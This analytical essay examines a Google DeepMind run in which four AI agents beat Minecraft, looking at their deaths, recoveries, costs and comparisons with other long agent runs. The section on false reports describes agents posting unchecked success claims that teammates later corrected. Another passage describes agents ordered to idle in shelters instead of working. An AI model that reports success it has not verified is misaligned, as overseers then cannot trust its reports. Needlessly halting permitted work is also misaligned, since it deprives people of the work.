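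The cause of a death also reveals little about what went wrong. Auratian once drowned, for example. Its program may have sent it into deep water, or may have ended while it was still swimming, or something may have pushed it in. These would be different faults in an agent's play, but a list of causes would record each as a drowning.

### Deaths on purpose

Some of the deaths were planned. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, the dragon was stuck. To reset it, all four agents had to leave the End, because the game unloads that dimension only when no player is there. They jumped into the void within six minutes of each other, died and respawned at their beds in the Overworld. During those six minutes, the team's death rate was almost twice its average.

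Faldor and colleagues note that human players use the same shortcut. The End's exit portal opens only once the dragon is dead, so until then a player can leave only by dying. Every trip out of the End before the win therefore added a death to the total, whether it was to reset the dragon or to fetch supplies.

At least four of the 605 deaths were deliberate. The true number could be much higher, because the agents adopted a standing rule of leaving the End to free a stuck dragon. The log alone probably isn't enough to identify these deaths, since an accidental fall into the void looks much like a jump. Reading the agents' programs would distinguish the two, because an agent had to write code to jump on purpose.

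### Cheap deaths and expensive ones

The loss from an accidental death depended mostly on what the player was carrying. A player that had just respawned at its bed with nothing could die again and lose only the time it took to walk back. Janesick's death with the twelve blaze powder was one reason the team took more than six hours to bring powder home, and probably few other deaths lost the team as much.

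Auratian was carrying all twelve finished eyes when it drowned. This cargo was more valuable, since each eye contains an ender pearl as well as blaze powder, but the team lost only minutes because bulicame was eight meters away and collected the eyes before they vanished. The two deaths count the same in the total, and neither the cause of death nor the value of the cargo would have been enough to predict which one would set the team back more.

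The death count omits some losses. In the Nether, a fireball from a Ghast, a large flying monster, destroyed a pile of items lying on the ground. This loss was separate from any death that had left the items there.

Even if each of the 605 deaths had taken only two minutes of a player's time on average, together they would have used about 20 player-hours, or 19% of the total. At five minutes each, they would have used 50 player-hours, or 46%.

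Faldor and colleagues do not say where the players' beds were, which could make a large difference here. If the beds were in the village, five minutes' walk from the stronghold, the walks back after the 69 dragon deaths alone would have taken almost six player-hours, compared with almost no time if the beds were next to the End portal.

### Failed programs are a separate count

The run's 605 deaths are easy to confuse with its program errors because the two counts are so close. Of the 2,783 programs, 22% ended in an error. That is about 610 programs, or between 598 and 626 allowing for rounding, a range that includes 605. Hawking mentions both the deaths and the error rate in the same passage as signs of clumsy play.

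The similarity appears to be a coincidence. A program ends in an error when its code cannot continue, for example because it calls a function incorrectly or requires an item the player does not have. This can happen while the player is safe.

A player can also die without its program stopping. One second after Janesick burned to death, a message appeared in chat under its name, saying it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. An agent needs longer than a second to read a result and write a message, so this one almost certainly came from a program that was still running after the death.

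Some programs probably failed because the player died, and some players probably died because a program failed and left them in a dangerous place. The published figures do not include counts of either. The 22% may also include programs that ran out of time, which would make it a poorer measure of coding mistakes. Adding the two totals to get some 1,200 failures would count some events twice and give a typing error the same weight as the loss of twelve blaze powder.

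### The case that the agents had poor control

The count may mean that the agents were bad at keeping a player alive from moment to moment. The players died every 11 minutes, even though they were on the easiest setting that still allows them to win and Mineflayer gave the agents' programs the exact position of every creature nearby. The programs could therefore detect a monster coming up from behind, which is often how human players die.

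The delay between programs makes this reading plausible. On average, 85 seconds passed between the end of one program and the start of the next, and the player usually stood still in the meantime. On Easy, a zombie does 2.5 points of damage per hit, so it kills an unarmored player with all 20 health points in eight hits. At one hit a second, that takes about eight seconds. Even at one hit every ten seconds, a player that didn't heal would die before the average gap ended.

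The same calculation shows that "even on Easy" is a weaker criticism than it sounds. On Normal, the zombie would need seven hits to kill the player, only one fewer than on Easy. That extra hit does not help a player whose agent is thinking for more than a minute. Easy matters far more against the dragon, because it reduces the dragon's damage much more than a zombie's.

Knowing where the monsters are is also of little use during a pause. The agent sees a creature's position only if a program reports it, and the creature has moved by the time the agent decides what to do. The information protects a player only if code that can act on it is already running, such as code that makes the player retreat whenever a monster comes within a few blocks.

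The agents could write such code, and they used a background loop to keep a player afloat in water. A similar loop could have watched for monsters while an agent was thinking. The delay came with the setup, but it is only a partial excuse because the agents had a way to work around it. The death rate suggests that whatever protection they built did not work very well.

The saved data could be used to count the accidental deaths that happened while no program was running. Players spent about 60% of their time this way, so if they were equally likely to die at any moment, about 60% of the accidental deaths, or some 360, would have happened then. A much higher share would point to the pauses as the main problem, while a much lower one would mean that players mostly died while carrying out instructions, which would point to the agents' plans and code.

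### The case that they had little reason to avoid dying

The count can also be read in light of the agents' instructions, in which the developers said that defeating the dragon was "the only criterion". The published part of the objective doesn't mention deaths or set a deadline. Dead players soon returned to the game, so an agent that died taking a risk usually only had to walk back and try again.

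On this view, the 605 deaths show a lack of caution that made sense under the rules. The jumps into the void support this view, since they show that the agents were willing to die on purpose when it was useful. People learning to beat a difficult boss often play the same way, running in repeatedly to find out what works.

*Agents in Games* (2026), a report from the American startup investor Y Combinator, offers a loose comparison. It describes 50 agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and played survival Minecraft for three hours. They also acted through tools based on Mineflayer, but their goal was to build a thriving civilization. They cut down almost every tree within reach, then spent the rest of the run in crowded shelters, where they kept a ledger of rations and issued permits. This looks much more cautious than the dragon hunt, but the different goal may not be the reason. Fifty players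 who start in one place soon run short of food, and the agents also ran on a different model.

The developers' general instructions suggest that the agents had a reason to care about deaths. The developers told the agents never to meet the same obstacle twice and to replace unreliable methods with better tools. A player that dies every 11 minutes is not reliable, and the same dragon killed players 69 times. But the agents could still have followed the instruction about obstacles if they counted only things that stopped their progress and treated a quick death as a minor delay. The 69 deaths to the dragon may also have come from many different mistakes.

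The agents also tried to avoid some deaths. Between attempts to kill the dragon, they wrote down rules such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive in the End, and approaching the dragon only while it was perched. They would have had no reason to write these rules if dying had made no difference to them.

The deaths of janesick and auratian are the strongest evidence that the agents could not simply choose to stay alive. One died carrying all the blaze powder the team needed, and the other died carrying all the eyes. If the players had died so often only because dying usually had minor consequences, they should have been much safer when carrying these items. Two cases that the developers picked for their story cannot establish a rate, and the agents may have carried valuable items safely on many other trips. But these cases show that the agents' control failed at least twice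 when a great deal depended on it.

The evidence best fits a combination of the two readings. Slow control explains why the players were in danger so often, and the agents did not put more work into protecting them because most deaths set them back very little. The 605 deaths therefore can't all be dismissed as harmless experiments or all counted as mistakes.

### What would settle the question

A human death count under the same rules would show how unusual 605 deaths is. Groups of four experienced Minecraft players could play on Easy in a random world, losing their belongings when they die. Because people can react within a second, comparing them with the agents still wouldn't separate the effects of judgment and controls. A second group could play through Mineflayer and wait 85 seconds between commands. If they also died every few minutes, the agents' deaths would be due more to the controls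 than to the model.

The server log contains the time of every death, so Google DeepMind could count deaths for each of the thirteen steps and see whether the rate was highest in the Nether, in the End or during ordinary work in the Overworld. It could also make a reasonable estimate of what a player lost in each death by comparing the player's inventory before and after in the saved program output, and see whether players died less often when they had more to lose.

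The most useful experiment would be to repeat the run and tell the agents to avoid dying. If they used as many tokens as before, each run would cost about $1,040 at Google's standard price (the original cost about $520 at the introductory price). Separating the effect of the new instruction from luck and differences between worlds would take several runs with each set of instructions. If the agents died far less often and won in about the same time, the original death rate was mostly a result of how they chose to play. If they died as often as before, they lacked the control to do better. If they stayed alive but took much longer or never reached the dragon, their original progress depended on taking risks that often killed them, and they would be a poor choice for work in which one failure can't be undone.

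## How the agents recovered, and where they were slow to

The agents could recover from almost all of their failures in Minecraft, so the outcome depended on how soon they noticed a failure and what they changed afterwards. They dealt with faulty code, dropped items and false reports within minutes. But they took more than six hours to bring blaze powder home, and they fought in the End for about seven and a half hours before targeting the crystals healing the dragon.

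### Repairs to the code

Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. The fix went into a helper function, which is code that an agent writes once and reuses. Faldor and colleagues found this function in 655 programs, 24% of the total, and all four agents wrote some of them. The team had probably run only a few dozen programs before the warning, so nearly all of the run came after it.

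Code is a good place to keep such a lesson because a helper function applies the fix every time a program calls it, whereas a note in memory helps only if the agent reads it at the right moment.

A second fault came from the time limits on programs. When a program reached its limit, the agent got the output so far and moved on, but the old code could keep running in the game. The player might receive commands from two programs at once, one sending it to a chest and the other back to a mine. The agents solved this with a counter that made leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 programs (55%) refer to it.

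With a counter of this kind, each new program usually raises a shared number by one and stores the result. Its loops keep checking the shared number and stop when it no longer matches the stored one, which means a newer program has started. The program janesick used to locate the stronghold seems to include such a check, because its loop for tracking a thrown eye runs only while a function called isCancelled returns false.

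Both counts show that the agents adopted the fixes, but not how many errors the fixes prevented. Over the whole run, an average of 22% of programs ended in an error, but the rate could have dropped from 40% to 10% or stayed the same throughout.

The agents kept 146 pieces of code and data available between programs, including 42 helper functions. Some of these counted items or stopped a walk that took too long. Another was a background loop that kept a player afloat in water. The agents may have written it in response to auratian drowning with the team's twelve Eyes of Ender, or to an earlier drowning. If they already had the loop when auratian died, it wasn't running or didn't work.

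### Twelve eyes in the water

When auratian drowned on the way to the stronghold, bulicame was eight meters away. Both janesick and auratian messaged bulicame where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and it collected them all with two and a half minutes left.

Half of the five minutes had already passed, although walking eight meters takes about two seconds. Most of the delay probably came from waiting for bulicame to start its next program, since it could not see the messages until then. Each player started a new program every 141 seconds on average, which is close to the time the rescue took. If bulicame had just begun a five-minute program, it would have seen the warnings too late.

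The rescue was quick and well coordinated, but the team had created the risk itself by giving all twelve eyes to one player. The team had already lost twelve blaze powder when janesick died carrying it. Dividing the eyes among the four players would have put only three at risk in any one death. The team may have sent bulicame as an escort, which would have been a sensible precaution, or bulicame may have been nearby by chance.

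### False reports

One of auratian's programs posted a chat message reporting a success that had not happened. Two minutes later auratian withdrew the claim, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". The program had apparently posted the message without first checking whether the step had worked.

Just after burning to death, janesick told the team it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Minecraft normally announces deaths in the chat, so gyldenia probably saw the death and the claim together. Without the correction, the other players might have planned around powder that no longer existed.

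A check by a teammate is useful because the agent that wrote a faulty program may also misread its result. But all four agents ran on the same model, so an error that came from the model itself could have seemed just as plausible to the other three. Gyldenia only had to compare two messages to make the correction.

In the two corrections, agents followed the developers' instructions to check results and report honestly. The programs that sent the original messages did neither. Faldor and colleagues don't say how many other false reports there were or how many went uncorrected. The team sent only 229 messages before the win, so a person with the server log could check every claim by hand.

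All of these repairs took two to three minutes, about the time an agent needed to finish one program and start another, so the agents could hardly have reacted faster with the controls they had. Shortening this cycle would have helped with problems that were obvious from a chat message or a program's output. The team's two longest delays involved a different kind of problem.

### Six hours to bring home blaze powder

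Janesick found a Nether fortress and its spawner, a block that keeps producing blazes, about three hours into the run. The team had its first blaze rods 1 hour and 20 minutes later. It built a shelter beside the spawner, called the shelter the South Pillbox, and built a bridge across a lake of lava.

When janesick burned to death, it was carrying twelve blaze powder, made from six rods and exactly enough for twelve eyes of ender. The team could rescue the eyes later because they fell into water, but if janesick died in fire or lava, its teammates had nothing left to collect.

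A Ghast's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items in a separate accident. Auratian then posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick posted the root cause and a fix. A Ghast also blew a gap in the bridge, and the agents patched it with basalt, a rock found in the Nether.

The two accidents probably explain only part of the delay. Janesick took 1 hour and 20 minutes to get the first rods after finding the fortress, and the team then took almost five times as long to turn powder into an eye. Even if each accident had forced the team to restart the search for blazes with nothing, the two searches would account for less than half of that time. More deaths on the way home, trouble with the route and failed hunts could explain the rest.

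The agents' speed in writing their rule is also little evidence that it worked. The rule would have succeeded if the team had kept crossing the same ground and lost no more items to Ghasts. Faldor and colleagues describe the exchange as an example of turning losses into rules, but they do not report how the team fared against Ghasts afterwards.

The agents might have lost less by carrying powder home in small amounts as soon as they had it, since an eye needs only one powder. Each trip would have been just as dangerous, but an agent who died would have lost one or two powder instead of twelve. A single eye would also have been enough to start looking for the stronghold. The published account does not show whether the agents considered this plan.

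### Seven and a half hours before the crystals

After entering the End, the agents read the dragon's internal state between attempts and wrote their rules about the arrival platform, the dragon's perch and the reset. They also built a bridge from the arrival platform to the main island and a staircase up its cliff. Both structures stayed in place when a player died, so the team made some lasting progress.

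About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon and worked out how to reach them without a pickaxe. A player would stack dirt under itself to climb beside a pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. Gyldenia destroyed six of the ten crystals, and bulicame, with 2.5 of its 20 health points left, struck the final blow against the dragon.

The earlier attacks achieved so little because the dragon heals quickly. It has 200 health points, and a crystal within range restores one point every half second, so it can recover from almost any wound in 100 seconds. That is less than the average time between the starts of a player's programs, so if one player wounded the dragon and that player's agent then stopped to plan the next attack, the dragon could be back at full health before the attack began.

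### Why the diagnosis took so long

The agents may not have had the information that crystals heal the dragon, or they may have had it but not used it, or had it but not worked out how to reach the crystals.

Ignorance of the game is the least likely explanation. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, and the healing crystals are a basic part of the dragon fight. In the Nether, the same agents had used a much subtler detail of the game. Endermen are almost three blocks tall and teleport toward a player who looks at them, so the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high and let the Endermen come to them. The agents also had web search. Google DeepMind could test whether the model knew about the crystals by asking it why an Ender Dragon's health keeps returning to full, which would cost a few cents.

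There is better reason to think the agents knew the fact but did not apply it. Their rules for the End dealt with two pressing problems, staying alive and getting a stuck dragon moving. None of the published rules from before the 21-hour mark concerned the dragon's health, although the agents could read it. In the early fights, players may have died before doing enough damage for the healing to be noticeable. An agent that condensed its history may also have kept the latest rule but dropped the older health readings that would have revealed a pattern.

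The pickaxe suggests that the players had trouble reaching the crystals. Auratian's plan would have been unnecessary if they had already had an easy way up. Obsidian is slow to mine even with the right pickaxe, and players can't collect the pale stone that covers the End's islands without one. Players who had just died had lost their tools, but they could dig dirt by hand in the Overworld and take it with them, so the method suited a team that kept dying. Each crystal still took 28 minutes on average, so reaching them was hard even once the team knew how.

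Tom's Hardware attributes the agents' success in the End to the dirt, while Faldor and colleagues list the diagnosis first and the climbing method second. This order suggests that the agents had not been treating the crystals as the obstacle. Most likely, the agents had the relevant fact from training but failed to connect it to the fight, and the difficulty of the climb made the crystals easier to overlook.

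A search of the programs, chat and shared notes for the word "crystal" could confirm or refute this:

- If the word hardly appears before the 21-hour mark, the agents had not brought the fact to bear.
- If the notes mention that crystals heal the dragon but no program targets them, the agents had the fact in writing and failed to act on it.
- If earlier programs tried to climb the pillars or shoot the crystals, access was the main obstacle.

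In other long tasks too, a longer briefing can supply a missing fact and better tools can solve an access problem, but an agent that has the fact and doesn't use it needs a reason to question its plan. Noting the dragon's health at the start of each attempt in the End could have provided one, because it would have shown that the previous attempts hadn't lowered it.

### What the game and the setup supplied

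The agents' recoveries depended on their own decisions, on features of Minecraft and on the developers' setup. The table separates the agents' decisions from the other two factors.

| Problem | What the agents did | What the game or setup supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting quirk | Found a way around it and reused the fix | Error messages, shared memory and stored code |
| Twelve dropped eyes | Sent the place and deadline, then collected them | Five minutes before items vanish, and a chat that reaches everyone |
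| False reports | Compared claims with events | A shared chat, and instructions to verify and be honest |
| Stuck dragon | Recognized the problem and left the End together | Free return after death, and a dimension that unloads when empty |
| Server failures | No reported part in the repair | Automatic restart from a recent save |

Being able to return after death without penalty helped the agents most. They could test one idea after another against the dragon, and each new attempt could use the bridge and staircase they had already built.

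The agents could not undo a mistake by loading an earlier save, as players can in many games, because the server restored a save only when the server itself failed. When janesick burned along with the powder, the team had to get more.

The developers supplied the shared memory, but the agents turned some of their lessons into working code. Their instructions included nothing about rescuing items or storing pearls in a chest. A team without that memory could still have used the chat, but each agent would have had to keep the messages every time its history was condensed.

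The reset is the feature least likely to exist elsewhere. The agents could restore a broken room by having everyone leave it, but an agent that breaks a company's database usually has no such reset. A reader using the run as evidence about such work would have to set aside the recoveries that relied on the reset or on deaths having no penalty. That would leave the crafting fix, the two corrected reports and the crystal diagnosis, although the agents reached the diagnosis after hours of fighting that was possible only because deaths had no penalty.

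### How to tell whether the agents learned

If the agents learn from their failures, they should repeat them less often. The clearest sign would be fewer deaths or program errors per hour within one stage of the game. Comparing different stages would be misleading, because the Nether is more dangerous than a village and a long bridge needs different code from a furnace. Another sign would be a cause of failure disappearing after the agents write a rule about it, though they still face the same danger.

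The dragon's 69 kills could help test whether the players got better at surviving after auratian's diagnosis. The diagnosis came about 7 hours and 27 minutes after the team arrived in the End, and the win came another 6 hours and 14 minutes later. If the dragon had killed players at a constant rate, about 38 of the deaths would have come before the diagnosis and 31 after it. Chance alone would typically shift that split by about four deaths in either direction, so 46 or more deaths before the diagnosis would suggest that the players had improved.

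Even that result would need careful interpretation, because deaths tend to cluster, which makes chance differences larger, and because a player on top of a pillar faces different risks from one on the ground. A fair comparison would count deaths per approach to the dragon as well as per hour.

The published data do not settle the matter. The timeline of deaths allows an estimate of whether deaths became rarer, but testing a rule also requires the cause of each death. Faldor and colleagues give only an overall rate for program errors. The times at which the ten crystals were destroyed are also of limited use, because the pillars differ in height and ten events are too few to distinguish the effect of practice from luck.

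The evidence for learning is strongest in the code, where a fix discovered in the first twenty minutes spread to all four agents. The team also clearly found a better strategy in the End, since it won within hours of changing its approach. It is unknown whether the team's many smaller rules made the players any safer, but Google DeepMind could find out from the server log and the saved programs without running the agents again.

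### When fewer deaths meant less progress

In Y Combinator's experiment, 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents died 34 times in three hours, with 22 of the deaths in the first 20 minutes. That falling death rate is not enough to judge their recovery by, because a dead player soon returned and lost only what it had been carrying, as in the dragon hunt.

| Period | Deaths | Player-hours | Deaths per player-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
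| Y Combinator, first 20 minutes | 22 | 17 | 1.3 |
| Y Combinator, remaining 2 h 40 min | 12 | 133 | 0.09 |
| Google DeepMind, whole run | 605 | 109 | 5.6 |

The death rate in Y Combinator's world fell by 93% after the first 20 minutes, largely because its agents gave up on risky work. Judged by death rate alone, they learned far more from dying than the dragon hunters did. A zombie killed one agent, Rafe, after a coal-mining trip, and a spider killed another, Vera, at a farm full of monsters. The agents recorded each death in a shared file and huddled in shelters on the following nights.

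After the third night, Ada, an agent the others treated as their leader, ordered them to stop distant scouting and optional building and to "idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks". This order ruled out much of the exploration that might have led to more food. By contrast, the Gemini agents' rule to approach the dragon only while it perches makes an attack safer but still allows one.

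Hunger was a reason for the order to stay inside, along with fear of dying. Ada's memo described a hungry workforce, and hungry players in Minecraft stop regaining health, so the order made some sense in the short term. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, blames the failure on "paralyzing bureaucracy" instead. The agents sent about 5,900 messages, many of them about approvals and rations. That was 39 per player-hour, compared with about two in the dragon hunt.

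The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that Gemini 4 Argon recovers better than GPT-6.1 Sol. Y Combinator's agents had one-ninth of the time and more than twelve times as many players to feed. Their goal of a thriving civilization was also vague enough that keeping everyone alive could count as progress. The Gemini agents had to kill the Ender Dragon, which they couldn't do from inside a shelter, so they had to keep going back. A fairer test would give both models the same goal, number of players and amount of time, and count completed steps as well as deaths.

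## Comparing the run with other long agent runs

Other agents also finished long games in 2026. Two community projects killed the Ender Dragon, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal and won the dungeon game NetHack. These runs could help show whether $520 and 605 deaths are high or low, but any comparison has to allow for differences in the games, the help each agent had and what each bill covers.

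### What has to match

The difficulty setting alone can greatly change an agent's results. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models win more than 90% of games on this card game's easiest setting and at most 20% on its hardest. If every game costs the same, a win on the hardest setting costs at least 4.5 times as much as one on the easiest. Minecraft's difficulty settings work differently, so this ratio doesn't apply to a dragon hunt on Normal.

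The difficulty of a run also depends on its world. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can look up locations and plan a route in advance. Agents in a random world have to explore, and some random worlds are easier than others. The Gemini team was fairly lucky. Auratian found 55 blocks of lava in a village, and a Nether portal needs only ten blocks of obsidian, which can be made from lava. The stronghold's portal room was about 1,480 blocks from the center of the map, and the game places the nearest strongholds between 1,280 and 2,816 blocks out.

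Human-written tools can contain part of the solution. An agent that reads exact positions as text also has an easier job than one that has to recognize a monster in a screenshot. The number of agents affects the cost, the elapsed time and the number of deaths.

Reported costs can also measure different things. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* gives a cost of $571.18 for 3,336 tool calls, meaning requests by the model to do something in the game. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who ran the experiment, later said that a $200 subscription had covered it. The $571 figure is the better one to compare with Google DeepMind's $520, because both apply list prices to the tokens used. However, the $520 covers four Minecraft agents, or $130 each, while the Portal run used only one agent.

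### Two other dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues cite both community projects. In AI Bengineering's run of 15 September 2026, a single agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level tools, which are ready-made commands the model can call. The Gemini agents instead had to write a program for everything they did.

AI Bengineering's agent had a harder game because the dragon hits much harder on Normal than on Easy, and the agent had no teammates to pick up what it dropped. How much its tools made up for this depends on what they do. A tool that digs out a single block saves the model little work, but one that fights a monster until it is dead would keep reacting while the model waited, avoiding the pauses that left the Gemini players idle between programs. The token cost also excludes the work of writing and testing the tools.

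Malde's project paired a planner with a second model that selected the actions. The agent played on Peaceful difficulty with a fixed seed chosen for speedrunning. Players can't make Eyes of Ender on Peaceful, so unless the difficulty changed during the run, the End portal must already have contained all twelve eyes, which happens in very few worlds.

In such a world, an agent can skip five of the thirteen steps, from the Nether portal to the Eyes of Ender. Those five took the Gemini team 9 hours and 39 minutes, or 35% of its run. A known seed can also make it unnecessary to search for the stronghold, and monsters' attacks do no damage on Peaceful difficulty. Even a very low death count in Malde's run would therefore be poor evidence that his agent played better than the Gemini team.

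Faldor and colleagues give no time, cost or number of deaths for either project. Their account shows that other agents had killed the dragon, but not whether any did it more cheaply.

### The claim to be first

Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents. They add that nobody had scouted the world beforehand and that the team's only human-written software for the game was Mineflayer.

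The claim depends on those conditions, which exclude AI Bengineering's run because its agent had 37 extra tools and Malde's because it had a fixed seed. Without them, AI Bengineering's run would be a counterexample, since the paper describes it as an end-to-end dragon kill and dates it about a month before the paper came out. The paper doesn't date its own run, so the order of the two wins is unclear.

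The conditions cover only the ways in which Google DeepMind's setup was stricter. They leave out difficulty and the number of players, where AI Bengineering's setup was stricter. AI Bengineering's is the only one of these three dragon kills on Normal difficulty, which a headline about the first AI to beat Minecraft would obscure.

Claims of this kind also go out of date quickly. On 16 September, the Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* included the claim that GPT-6 Astra had gone further in Minecraft than any previous AI system, but AI Bengineering's agent had killed the dragon the day before.

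The words "AI agents" also matter, because AltoClef, a bot that follows a strategy scripted by people, beat Minecraft on its own in 2021. Learning systems took longer. In 2022 the research project MineDojo listed killing the dragon, starting with bare hands in a fresh world, as one of its moonshot goals. According to Faldor and colleagues, long runs by language models had since concentrated on Overworld goals such as diamond tools. Voyager, a close predecessor, also wrote Mineflayer programs, but its developers gave it an automatic curriculum, which set its next task, and a growing library of skills.

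The Gemini run got much further than that earlier work, with less help. Its main novelty is how little the developers added specifically for Minecraft, and "first to kill the dragon" is a poor description of the run.

### How the surrounding software changes the result

A model's harness is the software around it. The harness controls what input the model receives, what actions it can take and what it keeps in memory, and it can matter as much as the choice of model.

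ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a different harness, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

Agents with higher scores often cost more to run, because an agent can raise its score by thinking for longer or trying again. A high score may then reflect little more than a big budget. A low cost can also mislead if the agent gave up early, so the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, lists cost next to accuracy for the agents it tests. The Minecraft run has a detailed cost, but its only accuracy figure is one win.

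The gap between harnesses is even larger for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, while Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports 99.95% from its own test of the same model. Different puzzles may explain some of the gap, because ARC Prize keeps some of them private and an outside company presumably used the public ones. Strands also has a product to promote. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to credit the model alone for the dragon kill by AI Bengineering, which also used Opus 5.

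Agents playing Pokémon have used very different harnesses as well. Strands recounts that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with what Anthropic called a "minimal, vision-only harness". The agent had to recognize walls and doors from screenshots, while the Gemini agents got the positions of such objects from Mineflayer. In other ways Pokémon is more forgiving than Minecraft, because very little happens until the player presses a button, and a player who loses a battle goes back to a healing center with less money.

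Gemini 3 Pro's earlier run through Pokémon Crystal used 1.88 billion tokens over roughly 24,178 turns. The Minecraft team used 1.37 billion tokens over about 24,000 model calls. These similar totals don't show that the games are equally hard, because a harness that condenses its history sooner could finish the same game with far fewer tokens.

### Games that wait for the player

In the Portal run, GPT-6 Astra could think for as long as it needed. The technology site Notebookcheck explains that CozyBlaze used a modified version of SourcePauseTool to freeze the game until the model had worked out its next moves, which then played out in real time.

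The Gemini agents had no such protection, so monsters could attack their players between programs. Freezing the game during these pauses would have prevented any deaths in them, but the four players shared one world, so the game would have had to stop for all of them whenever one agent was thinking. Nobody knows how many of the 605 deaths happened during these pauses, so there is no fair way to adjust the total for a comparison with Portal.

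In NetHack, too, time passes only when the player makes a move, but death ends the game permanently. Players explore a randomly generated dungeon drawn in text characters, and winning is called ascending. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. As far as Kenny can determine, no agent based on a language model had done so before.

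The dragon in Minecraft killed the Gemini players 69 times before they won. In NetHack, any one of those deaths would have ended the attempt, and the agent would have had to start again in a new dungeon without its equipment. The NetHack agent won after 37,140 turns under that rule, so its win is much better evidence that an agent can avoid an irreversible failure, at least when it has time to think before every move.

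The NetHack agent had its own advantages. It could consult outside information, including the game's source code, and it played a dwarven Valkyrie, which experienced players consider one of the easiest characters to win with. It won on its third game, after coming close in one of the first two. The cost of the win should include all three games, whereas Google DeepMind's first launch succeeded.

Outsiders can check the NetHack win more easily than the Minecraft run. Kenny's agent played on Hardfought, a public server that keeps its own record of the finished game, while Google DeepMind ran the Minecraft server itself.

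Both agents wrote some of their own tools. In January, Kenny had believed that a language model would need a meticulously handmade harness to ascend, and had watched several models struggle with the one he built. In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness without any code from Kenny. It used helper code for tedious actions and kept its memory in files, much as the Gemini agents wrote helper functions and shared notes. Both the harness and the model changed between Kenny's two tests, so their effects can't be separated. But together with the Minecraft run, the tests suggest that recent models can build much of the game-specific software that people used to write for them.

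### One agent or four

None of these runs shows whether four agents did better than one would have for the same money. At the run's average of $4.80 per player-hour, $520 pays for four players for 27 hours or one player for 109. AI Bengineering's agent won playing alone, but it used a different model and many more ready-made tools.

Having a team helped the Gemini agents at several points. Teammates collected pearls while janesick looked for blazes, bulicame rescued the twelve eyes, and gyldenia caught a false report. But a lone agent would have had less to coordinate. It could have reset the stuck dragon by jumping into the void once, without waiting for three others to jump too, and it would have experienced every failure itself instead of reading about some in a teammate's notes.

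Vals AI's 141-hour Minecraft test shows what can happen to an agent that plays alone. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-6 Astra put its most valuable items in a chest, and that a creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest and the agent's bed. Afterwards the agent spent several hours farming potatoes. One explosion doesn't erase what an agent has built elsewhere or learned about the world, so the article exaggerates when it describes the loss as effectively resetting progress to zero. But the agent had no teammate who could lend it a sword or armor.

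The Gemini team could have had a similar accident, since it kept 15 ender pearls in one shared chest. It would still have had four players with their own equipment, and probably some who remembered where to find more pearls. But one explosion in a test of a different model is only weak evidence in favor of teams in general. A lone agent could also protect its valuables by dividing them among several chests.

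A direct test would give one Gemini 4 Argon agent and a team of four the same instructions and token budget, and repeat this in several random worlds. It should also include four agents playing alone in separate worlds, each with a quarter of the budget. Those agents couldn't recover one another's items or share discoveries, but one agent's fatal misunderstanding wouldn't spread to the others. If a group of four solo agents produced at least one win as often as the team won, teamwork would have added little for a developer who needs only one success. Faldor and colleagues ran a single team once, so their data can't be used to make this comparison.

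Cells in the table below are blank where the accounts give no figure. Costs are at list prices, and Google DeepMind's cost is at the introductory price.

| Run | Agents | Conditions | Ready-made help | Time | Steps | Token cost | Deaths or failed games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Minecraft | 4 | Easy, random world | Mineflayer with pathfinding | 27 h 14 min | 2,783 programs | About $520 | 605 deaths |
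| AI Bengineering, Minecraft | 1 | Normal | 37 high-level tools | | | | |
| Malde, Minecraft | Planner and action model | Peaceful, fixed seed | | | | | |
| Vals AI, Minecraft (no win reported) | 1 | | | 141 h | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Pokémon Crystal | 1 | | | 17 days, including downtime | About 24,178 turns | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, Portal | 1 | Game frozen while the model thinks | Pause tool | 24 h | 3,336 tool calls | $571 | |
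| GPT-6 Astra, NetHack | 1 | Death ends the game | Source code to consult | | 37,140 game turns | | 2 failed games |

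## What one success says about reliability

Most of the long agent runs compared so far ended in a single win. A win shows that the agents can finish the task, but not how often they would. Faldor and colleagues describe "a single run, the first launch we tried" and add that it cannot show how reliably their setup succeeds.

### What a first launch rules out

Google DeepMind's team won on the first launch, so its win was not picked from many runs. A developer can make unreliable agents look good by launching them many times and publishing only the best run. A team that wins 10% of its runs has an 88% chance of winning at least once in 20 launches.

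Faldor and colleagues don't mention any dry runs, which are short trials of the equipment before the run that counts, but they may still have done some. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend dry runs in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, and did two before asking an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. If Faldor and colleagues did any, readers would need to know how far the agents got and what the researchers changed afterwards.

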